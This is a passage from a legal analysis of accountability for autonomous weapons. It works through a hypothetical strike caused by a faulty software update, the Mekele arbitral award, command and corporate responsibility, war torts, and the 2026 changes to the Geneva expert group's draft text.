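- both versions of the software, with the company's test results and internal messages
- the order, the data sheet, the intelligence summary and the record of who installed the update
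- the radio and console recordings, with their clocks compared
- the wreckage, hospital records and the accounts of survivors.

Engineers can then run the recorded sensor readings through both versions. If the old version ignores the lorries and the new one attacks them, the update caused the change. A comparison like this can often establish which change caused a strike even if nobody can explain why the software chose the target, so the opacity of machine learning may hamper investigators less than Bo and colleagues fear. Investigators still have to find out whether anyone should have foreseen the update's effect.

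The number of errors is also evidence. Suppose the logs show that the munitions examined 20 civilian vehicles and struck three. If each examination carried an independent 1% risk, which is the upper bound on the data sheet, the chance of three or more wrong strikes would be

1 − (0.99²⁰ + 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ + 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the investigators should look for a cause that the three strikes had in common.

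Bo and colleagues note that external investigators depend on states to share information, and that critics accuse internal inquiries of favouring military sources over civilian ones. The United Kingdom has suggested that the automatic recording an autonomous system needs might improve accountability, but only if someone outside the chain of command can read the records.

### The bombing of Mekele

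The closest precedent for the lorry case involved piloted aircraft. After their border war of 1998 to 2000, Eritrea and Ethiopia took their claims to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body in The Hague. Its *Partial Award* of April 2004 covers, among other things, an air raid on the Ethiopian town of Mekele.

On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft to Mekele, one after another. The city's airport housed military aircraft and was a lawful target. The Eritrean aircraft reportedly had computers that timed the release of the bombs once the pilot had lined up the target and pressed a switch. The first aircraft carried no bombs and strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. The third dropped its cluster bombs on the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. The Commission found that the fourth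 dropped at least one cluster bomb on the same neighbourhood an hour later, although Eritrea said it had hit the airport. Ethiopia counted 53 dead, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

Ethiopia argued that two aircraft could hardly have made the same mistake, so Eritrea must have meant to hit the neighbourhood. The Commission acknowledged that such a coincidence was unlikely but was not convinced that the strike was deliberate, because Eritrea had few aircraft and compelling reasons to use them against the airport. The Commission thought it possible that, in the confusion of the day, both computers had received the same inaccurate targeting data. The third pilot might also have released the bombs too early, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke. The Commission could not determine what had happened.

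The Commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable, taking Article 57 as the best statement of the governing standard. It did not fault Eritrea's choice of target or weapons. Nor did it fault the use of inexperienced pilots and ground crew, because Eritrea had few others and the law requires only feasible precautions. But two of the three bomb runs had not come close to their intended targets, which the Commission said showed "a lack of essential care". Eritrea had made matters worse by doing nothing to prevent a recurrence. The deputy commander of its air force had questioned only the third pilot, and had not had either aircraft or its computer inspected. Eritrea gave the Commission no evidence from the pilots and refused to identify them, so the Commission drew adverse inferences, counting the missing evidence against Eritrea. It concluded that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions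 and was liable for the deaths, injuries and damage.

A separate compensation phase ended in August 2009, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*. MyJoyOnline reported that the final ruling put a monetary value on the damage from the school bombing.

The award infers carelessness partly from the result. This is defensible, even though a careful attacker can miss, because the error happened twice and Eritrea, which held all the evidence, did not explain it. An army that hit one lorry, investigated at once and disclosed its logs would be in a much stronger position. The Commission also required clear and convincing evidence, and it rejected Ethiopia's claims over air strikes on another town, Adigrat, for lack of proof.

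The possibility of shared targeting data makes Mekele especially relevant to autonomous weapons. Six munitions running the same software will tend to make the same mistake, so repeated errors do not prove intent. But they do give the army reason to stop and look for the cause, and failing to do so can be evidence of a breach.

### Accidents and the conduct of companies

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, adopted rules in 2001 under which a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if no individual is guilty. Whether carelessness matters depends on the obligation. It matters for the duty of precaution in Article 57 because the article requires feasible precautions rather than a guaranteed result.

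States disagree about legal responsibility for accidents. Bo and colleagues report that the United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the law, while Switzerland maintains that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction causes them. The Mekele award supports a position between the two. Eritrea called the bombing an accident but lost because it had not shown enough care. In the lorry case, the army could have repeated the tests and recalled the munitions sooner, and calling the fault a malfunction does not excuse either omission.

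The acts of the commander and operator are clearly attributable to the state, because Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The army ordered the update, though it may not have controlled what the engineer wrote in the release note. The claim does not depend on attributing the company's conduct to the state, because the ministry's failure to test the update was the state's own conduct. If the state is a party to the Protocol, the missing legal review was a separate breach.

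If another country had supplied the munitions, it too might be responsible. The 2001 rules cover a state that knowingly assists another state's wrongful act, but lawyers dispute whether the supplier must also have intended to help with the violation.

The larger obstacle is finding somewhere to bring the claim. Ethiopia could bring its claim because the two governments had agreed to arbitrate. The families of the lorry drivers would usually have to persuade their own government to take up their case, and that government would then need a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over the other state.

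### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the failure to take precautions as a war crime. Both treaties criminalise making civilians the object of attack and, in certain circumstances, knowingly launching a disproportionate attack. A failure to take precautions can help prove these crimes. If a commander repeatedly refuses to find out who is on a road before attacking it, judges may infer that the commander meant to hit whoever was there.

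The two treaties define the crimes differently. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it causes death or injury, so prosecutors must prove that it did. The Rome Statute punishes intentionally directing an attack at civilians whatever the result. But its threshold for disproportionate attacks is higher than the Protocol's, because the expected harm must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Neither treaty makes it a separate crime to fire without aiming at a specific military target, which an autonomous weapon with a loose target profile may well do.

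The accused person's state of mind is usually the hardest thing to prove. The Protocol requires that the accused acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary and the Yugoslavia tribunal read this as including recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which covers people who mean to cause a result or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. For an attack on civilians, the difference looks like this:

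| What the commander expected at launch | State of mind | Protocol I, as the ICRC and the Yugoslavia tribunal read it | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munitions would hit civilians, and that was the aim | Direct intent | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| The munitions were virtually certain to hit civilians | Indirect intent | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| The munitions might well hit civilians, and the commander accepted the risk | Recklessness | Sufficient | Probably insufficient |
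| Nothing in particular, because the commander never asked who used the roads | Negligence | Insufficient | Insufficient |

The third row is the contested one. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) holds that the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, citing a 2012 ICC judgment. Bo and colleagues report a continuing debate about whether "intentionally" in the article on war crimes might include people who accept a high probability of an unlawful attack. The Protocol's wording on disproportionate attacks is also stricter than the table suggests, because it requires the accused to have known that the attack would cause excessive harm.

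Virtual certainty is a demanding standard. In the earlier planning example, munitions with a 5% error rate examined 40 civilian vehicles and had an 87% chance of hitting at least one. That plan was surely unlawful, but its commander might well escape conviction at the ICC because there was about a one-in-eight chance that the munitions would hit none of them.

The **commander** in the lorry case was reckless if they read the warnings about night flights and the quarry and accepted the risk. A commander who never opened the file was only negligent, so ignorance can seem to be a legal advantage. Courts can limit this by treating a deliberate refusal to read the file as evidence that the commander accepted the risk. Bo and colleagues add that using a weapon outside the limits set by its legal review or manual can help prove intent or knowledge.

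The **operator** knew from 2.10 that the munitions had hit a civilian lorry, but did not intervene. It is unclear whether failing to stop an attack counts as carrying one out. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act despite a duty to act. The delegates who negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions and left one out. Even where an omission counts, an operator who was busy with another alarm was probably negligent at most, while one who decided to let the strikes continue is in a much worse legal position.

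A programmer who deliberately added civilian lorries to the target profile would have the necessary intent. The engineer in the example hid a fault, perhaps to meet a deadline, and may have believed someone else would catch it. This conduct looks more like recklessness or negligence.

National law can go further. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others treat a failure of precaution as a disciplinary or administrative offence. Many careless commanders are more likely to be removed from command than imprisoned.

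### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Command responsibility appears to offer a way around the problem of intent. It makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. As Buchan and Tsagourias set out the doctrine, a prosecutor must show that:

1. the commander had effective control over subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes;
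2. the subordinates committed crimes or were about to;
3. the commander knew this or, under the Rome Statute, should have known it;
4. the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the competent authorities.

The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a narrower version of the third element, under which the commander must have had information that gave notice of the crimes. The Rome Statute also requires that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The ICC's judges disagreed about this link in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. Some looked for a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, while others thought prosecutors did not have to prove a causal link.

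The words "should have known" extend liability to negligence only for the commander, and a subordinate must still have committed a crime. If the operator in the lorry case was merely slow, there is no crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

Buchan and Tsagourias avoid this obstacle by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. They write about cyber weapons, such as the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges without contact with its operators, but most of their reasoning would also apply to a munition. They start from the Yugoslavia tribunal's view in the Halilović case that commanders are punished for their own neglect of duty and do not share their subordinates' guilt. Soldiers are subordinates because they work within an organised command system, even when they use their own judgement. An autonomous weapon works within the same system, and a commander may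 be able to restrict it, monitor it, switch it off or withdraw it.

Command responsibility is harder to apply to a weapon, because a weapon cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the doctrine requires only a wrongful act. If a mentally impaired soldier starts killing civilians, the commander must intervene even though the soldier may not be criminally responsible. They think the same duty applies when a weapon attacks civilians. They also suggest that a weapon might have knowledge and intent, since it can register circumstances and predict the effects of a strike. That suggestion is much weaker, but their main argument does not depend on it.

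On this theory, commanders could not use ignorance of the technology as a defence. They would have to learn what the weapon can and cannot do, question what it reports, install available updates that make it more accurate, and prevent automatic updates that might make it less lawful. After a wrongful strike, "repressing" the crime would mean having the fault corrected or taking the weapon out of service. The commander in the lorry case, who flew an untested version at night, would probably be liable.

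Critics object that the doctrine concerns relations between human beings and requires a subordinate who could be charged with an offence. In its principles, the Geneva expert group also warns against treating these weapons as people. Buchan and Tsagourias can answer that they hold the commander accountable, not the machine.

A more serious problem is that if an attack without a guilty mind counts as a crime, and negligence is enough to convict the commander, the theory creates a war crime of negligently using a weapon. The states that drafted the Protocol and the Rome Statute did not create such a crime for ordinary weapons. The Rome Statute also forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A court should therefore reject the theory as an account of current law. The theory is stronger as an argument for reform, but states that want to punish negligent commanders should create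 that offence openly and apply it to every kind of weapon.

The doctrine still applies in its ordinary form. If the operator let the strikes continue to hit the lorries, the operator committed a crime, and a commander who could have stopped it or who later covered it up may be liable. The doctrine also remains useful as a description of what commanders should control, which is how Miller uses it.

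### Programmers and manufacturers

The most natural way to prosecute an engineer would be as an accomplice who assisted someone else's crime, but Bo and colleagues identify difficulties with timing, causation and intent.

A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and engineers do much of their work in peacetime. This does not necessarily rule out liability, because people can help with a crime before it happens. But the longer the gap between the design and the attack, the harder it is to show that the engineer knew of the conflict and the likely crime. The engineer in the lorry case wrote the update during the war, so timing is not a serious obstacle there.

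**Causation.** An accomplice's help must have had a substantial effect on the crime. This can be hard to prove when several companies supplied the software, the sensor and the training data, and a commander may have changed the settings before launch. Comparing the two software versions could show that the update caused the lorry strikes, but not which of the 30 people who worked on it was responsible. For that, investigators also need the record of who changed and approved what.

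**Intent.** In general, an accomplice must know that the help will assist a crime. The Rome Statute also requires the accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who wants to deliver on time rarely has that purpose. A more basic problem is that there may be no crime to assist. If the commander and the operator were only negligent, the engineer has not assisted a war crime, however badly the engineer behaved.

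Some of the people involved also know more about the weapon than others. Bo and colleagues cite the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes, who argues that users of such complex weapons need heightened technical knowledge of how they work. Other experts think users need only know what effects the weapon will have in a particular attack. On either view, omitting a known fault from a release note may partly excuse the commander and make the engineer more blameworthy.

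Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a second commander, but only in exceptional cases where the programmer and the commander jointly control the weapon. They exclude manufacturers and other developers, who may instead be liable under national law, for example in tort (the law of civil wrongs).

The ICC can try only natural persons, not companies, and suing companies in national courts is difficult too. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), for example, a US federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They had sued the government and companies that helped to build the ship's Aegis combat system. US law bars claims against the government arising from the armed forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies.

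*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a US Supreme Court case about a military helicopter's escape hatch, gives contractors another defence. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The company in the lorry case would fail the last condition if it knew about the crane lorries. But the families would still have to overcome the *Koohi* ruling, and much of their evidence might be secret. The army has a better chance of recovering money from the company, provided the contract required the company to disclose test failures.

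### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that these difficulties make highly autonomous weapons immoral to use, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, programmers are not to blame for a learning machine's choices that they could not predict or control, particularly if they warned of the risk. Commanders are not to blame if their orders did not determine what the weapon attacked. The machine cannot be responsible because punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act beyond the control of the adults who send them without being fully responsible themselves.

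One reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to launch. Sparrow anticipated this and accepted that armies already treat the risk of a stray shell this way, but thought it unfair to apply the same reasoning to a weapon that actually chooses its own targets.

The duty of precaution weakens this response, because a reasonable commander would not launch a weapon whose behaviour is not reliably predictable, as Buchan and Tsagourias also point out. So if Sparrow's description of the weapon is accurate, someone is usually at fault for launching or approving it.

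That leaves weapons that are predictable overall but sometimes make mistakes. Even if everyone in the lorry case had done their work properly, one munition might still have hit a lorry. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2016) argues that the important question in such a case is whether the weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, not whether there is someone to blame. This is persuasive if the weapon makes civilians safer than the alternatives would, but much less so if the army uses it to protect its own soldiers at added risk to civilians.

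A narrower gap remains in criminal law, because carelessness can breach Article 57 but a war crime requires intent or recklessness. This gap predates autonomous weapons. Pilots flew the aircraft over Mekele, and the Commission held Eritrea liable without finding that any individual had committed a crime. But autonomy may make such cases more common, because more people contribute to each strike and fewer of them know what it will hit.

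### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would fill the gap with compensation instead of prison sentences. *War Torts* (2016) notes that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law suits such cases poorly because its purpose is to condemn the guilty. Tort law can make someone pay for harm without a finding of guilt, and it grew during the Industrial Revolution partly in response to dangerous machines. Crootof proposed that states be similarly liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law. A 2022 article with the same main title goes further, proposing that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war even when the attack was lawful.

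This would help the lorry drivers' families, who would not need to find out which official skipped which test. It could also encourage precautions. In the earlier planning example, keeping the munitions off the main road reduced the expected number of wrong strikes in eight hours from 0.4 to 0.08. If each wrong strike cost the army $1 million, the precaution would save $320,000 per mission on average. If each cost $5,000, which is closer to the condolence payments that American forces often made in Iraq and Afghanistan, it would save $1,600, too little for a general to notice.

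The proposal depends on states agreeing to it, and those with the most active armed forces would pay the most. A state that had to pay for lawful attacks might also dispute the facts to avoid paying, or come to treat civilian deaths as an ordinary expense. Compensation should therefore accompany the duty to investigate, not replace it, because a government that pays the families without examining the software may hit another lorry.

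### Likely outcomes in the lorry case

| Who | Fault | Criminal liability | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Installed the update without tests or a review | None | Liability for breaching Article 57 and, if it is a party to the Protocol, Article 36; compensation |
| Commander | Approved a night flight near the quarry | Possible under the Protocol if reckless; unlikely at the ICC | Discipline or removal; prosecution where national law punishes negligence |
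| Operator | Took 20 minutes to recall the munitions | Unlikely without a decision to let the strikes continue | Discipline or retraining |
| Engineer | Left the crane lorries out of the release note | Unlikely, as it requires knowledge or purpose and somebody else's crime | Dismissal; possible liability under national law |
| Company | Delivered the update with a fault its engineer knew about | None at the ICC | The army's claim under the contract; civil suits, with the obstacles described above |

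The state's liability is the clearest, as it was at Mekele, but in practice blame often falls first on the person closest to the event. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors had iced over and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. Much of the public discussion still focused on the pilots' errors.

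The operator in the lorry case fits this description. The 20-minute delay is easy to understand and there is a recording of it, whereas the evidence of the engineer's omission is in a company's files. But the operator was the last of four people who could have prevented the deaths, and probably had the least time and information, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

This does not excuse every operator, because some have enough time and information and still do nothing. Investigators can test for this by seating other trained operators at the same console, giving them the same munitions to watch and playing them the same radio message. If most of them recall the munitions within a minute, the operator has a personal failure to explain. If most of them also take 20 minutes, perhaps because alarms from the other munitions drown out the message, the investigators should turn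 to the people who designed the console and decided how many munitions one person could supervise.

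## Writing the duties into orders, contracts and treaties

In the lorry case, one of the officials who installed the faulty update might have repeated the trials if an order had made that official responsible for them. Article 57 does not assign work to particular posts, so governments have to assign it in orders to their own forces, contracts with suppliers or treaties with other states. An order binds only the people who serve the government that issues it. A contract can cover the work of company engineers, to whom Article 57 mostly does not apply, but usually only the buyer and the supplier can enforce it. A treaty is harder to change than an order or a contract, but it generally assigns tasks to "states" without specifying who in the state must carry them out.

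### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The rest of the directive is more specific about who must do what. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or get an operator's input before continuing. People who authorise, direct or operate it must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. If a later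 change makes the algorithms, targets or surroundings substantially different from those the officials approved, the weapon needs new approval. In an American version of the lorry case, investigators would therefore ask whether adding truck-mounted radars to the target profile was a substantial change.

The word "appropriate" is the weak point, because an operator can't tell from it whether to look at a radar before the munition dives. American officials defend it as deliberately flexible, because a ship's gun and a munition over a town need different kinds of supervision. That is a fair reason for not setting one level for every weapon, but someone must then set the level for each weapon and each mission. An order that uses only the word "appropriate" doesn't assign that task to anyone.

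The directive binds Pentagon personnel. A family that loses someone in a strike cannot sue under it, and a supplier must follow it only as far as its contract requires. Operator-supervised guns that defend crewed ships and bases do not need the senior approvals. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive those approvals when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

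The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, Xinhua, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

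### British and Australian policy

JSP 936, Britain's main order on military artificial intelligence (November 2024), requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, so that an identifiable person answers for how each organisation uses the technology. This is a better start than a general call for responsibility. But the order covers all of the ministry's artificial intelligence, from logistics to weapons, and an officer that senior will not know where a particular munition is searching. Lower-level orders still have to connect that officer to the commander and the test unit.

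Australia reviews autonomous weapons throughout their life, but according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's online professional journal, its published doctrine has not yet set a standard for command responsibility in algorithmic targeting. A unit that receives a reviewed weapon may therefore know the legal conditions on its use but not how much its commander must understand before launching it.

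### A supplier's limits on use

A supplier can also try to write its own precaution into a contract by ruling out certain uses of its product. Anthropic, whose Claude model was reportedly used in the Maven targeting system, sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

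Two federal courts reached different results on two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, each made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

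Both rulings concern the designations, so they do not settle whether a supplier may write limits on use into a defence contract. A government can still accept such limits. But a supplier that insists on them and keeps some influence over its software after delivery now has reason to fear exclusion from military work.

The government's worry about influence has some merit from the standpoint of precaution. If a company can alter or withdraw its software during an operation, the commander cannot be sure that the munition is running the version the army tested, and an operator may lose a means of checking targets in the middle of an attack. A written promise by the army not to use the software for certain purposes does not create this danger, because if the army broke the promise, the company could end the contract or go to court but could not interfere with a strike.

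A supplier's refusal to allow autonomous strikes may also be evidence about its model's reliability. If the supplier refuses because the model makes too many mistakes, the army should see the error rates before it overrides the refusal. A purely moral objection is no evidence about reliability. A contract could require the supplier to state its reason and hand over any relevant test results.

A supplier's limit is nevertheless a poor substitute for the state's own precautions, because the state can buy from a less demanding company. The state's commanders owe the same duties under Article 57 whichever software they use. A contract does make a limit somewhat more permanent. The Pentagon already had a rule about human judgement when it refused Anthropic's terms, but it can change that rule on its own. It would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

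### How the Geneva text changed

The Geneva expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible international instrument. It worked from a rolling text that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recorded provisional agreement, with no part final until all parts were agreed. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026 and included the elements in the report's conclusions.

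UNODA lists two intermediate drafts from June and July and another dated 3 September, one day before adoption. Much of the important bargaining took place at the end. According to 谭, The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session with the cameras off, nearly twice as many people as most delegations had. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

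**What counts as an autonomous weapon.** The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that could identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Paragraph 25 of the report requires only that the components be "operating together". Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, a loose network of sensors and computers might count as part of a weapon, and states might have to include all of it in a legal review. The chair thought the two wordings meant the same thing.

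Paragraph 25 also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had expressly included systems used only to damage objects or injure people. Hours before adoption, the chair stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, including the loss of life, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. On that reading, the radar munition qualifies even when it attacks an unattended radar, because its warhead can kill.

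The chair also explained that, under the description, munitions act as autonomous weapons if planners name a type of radar and leave the munitions to find examples, but not if planners pick out three particular radars and send the munitions against them. The same hardware can fly both missions, so an order should record which one the commander approved.

**Human judgement and control.** The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The report changed this to "control and human judgement", and delegations argued hard over the word order. The South Korean newsmagazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Hankyoreh 21, 2026) traces the distinction to a 2025 Pakistani proposal. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken the feasible precautions, while control meant being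 able to act on that judgement by starting, changing or stopping the attack. Portugal and Pakistan feared that if "human" described only the judgement, a state could claim that software alone supplied the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to apply to both.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a final-session meeting, records the case for the change. Israel thought people would tend to read "human judgement and control" as continuous supervision. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new one. Greece was willing because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

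That explanation removes most of the danger. A person who chooses the boundary programmed into a munition, and checks that the boundary works, is exercising a form of control. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A state that cited the new word order as permission to leave everything to software would be ignoring that requirement.

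Singapore objected to another proposal, to require that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing a threat that arrives within seconds. The objection is convincing for a ship's gun but much less so for a munition that circles for two hours. Limiting the requirement to cases where intervention is feasible would have met Singapore's concern without abandoning the requirement.

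**Measures during use.** Under the December draft, states "should" ensure control through measures that included a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area, duration and the number of engagements, and a means of deactivating the weapon. By the final session, the chair's text contained phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account". Bangladesh warned that this wording turned safeguards into options. Canada replied that the measures depended on the context and were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC answered that every user needs all of the measures, even though the details differ. Requiring users to be *able* to limit the search area does not impose the same limit on a gun in open water and a munition over a town.

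Hankyoreh 21 reports that the final text no longer mentions the number of engagements, although the meeting transcript shows that Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC had asked to restore it. In the lorry case, a shared limit of one strike would have ended the mission after the first lorry.

### Deletions and the objections behind them

The table compares provisions in the December draft with what happened to them.

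| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | Nobody may use the weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Deleted from the final report |
| Targets | States should restrict use to "military objects" within a defined perimeter | The restriction to military objects was gone by the July draft |
| Changes during a mission | The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human | Hankyoreh 21 reports its deletion |
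| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures | Deleted |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting or effects | Deleted |
| Legal review of new weapons | States should conduct one | Paragraph 37 uses "must", though Türkiye reads this as adding no new duty |

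The clearest legal dispute was over the rule on unforeseeable effects. Israel wanted to keep "limited" and drop "anticipated", arguing that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable estimate from the information they have, not to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought the paragraph repeated a more general rule that these weapons must be used lawfully. Austria answered that the paragraph had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law.

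Israel's wording is closer to Article 51 of the Protocol, which prohibits attacks whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires, but Austria had the better argument. A commander cannot limit effects that nobody can anticipate, and the proportionality rule depends on what the attacker expects. The deletion does not make such attacks lawful, because Article 51 and the customary rules still apply, but it leaves designers and commanders without a clear sentence to test their plans against.

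The June 2026 draft would also have required states to ensure that they could adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons operated. This requirement was not in the December text, and negotiators removed it in September. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. Türkiye added that absolute predictability was unrealistic for a system that learns, but Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered the delegates definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording, keeping and reconstructing the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. That definition is clear enough to put in a contract, so the objection about vague terms was weak by the time the requirement was removed.

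IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) repeats the Post's report that the deletions also included a duty for humans to review targets that artificial intelligence had selected. The closest passage in the December draft called only for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's selection and engagement functions, which a person could do before launch without seeing any target.

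A weaker provision on changes during a mission may have survived. In its statement hours before adoption, Türkiye still referred to a paragraph 36(d), which it understood to permit autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

### Life-cycle measures and accountability

For designers, the most damaging deletion is the review of modified weapons. The December draft covered changes like the faulty update in the lorry case. Article 36 still applies to new weapons, but states can disagree about when a modified weapon becomes a new one. A week later, the chair emphasised that the text still included a broad range of measures to reduce risk during the weapon's life and a requirement that its use and expected effects in different circumstances can be understood, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript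 of a preparatory meeting. That could still oblige a state to test an update, but only if the state accepts that the update might change the effects.

The accountability part of the December draft required states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of command, and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that might involve violations. It also required them to provide understandable screens and controls, instructions and training. The adopted report retains a part on responsibility and accountability. But Moon A-young of the peace group PEACEMOMO, who followed the meetings in Geneva, told Hankyoreh 21 that the loss of terms such as traceability had weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

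The report does not bind states, even where it says "must". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that the text is not evidence of settled customary law. This matters for the duties in Article 57 because Türkiye has not joined Protocol I. A lawyer could still cite the report to show that states agreed on the importance of control and human judgement, but would have to expect the other side to raise these points.

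Opinions of the result differed less than the deletions might suggest. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the agreement on core elements "no minor feat". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the group's progress.

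### What the ICRC would add

Even the fuller July draft mostly restated existing law, and the ICRC thinks a treaty should go further. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, proposes two more rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

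The ICRC's reasons for the ban on autonomous weapons that target people include risks beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify the weapons.

Both proposals would move responsibility from the commander to an earlier stage. If the ban applied to development, the designer could not lawfully write a profile for people, and the legal reviewer could reject the weapon without predicting every battle. The ICRC's text makes it unlawful to "develop and use" such weapons. A state might read that as covering only those who do both, so "develop or use" would be safer.

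The rule on targets also needs careful wording. The ICRC cites the December draft as an earlier version of the rule, but that draft referred to "military objects", a term the Protocol does not define. A requisitioned bus might count as a military object while it carries soldiers, but it is not a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's wording would exclude it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

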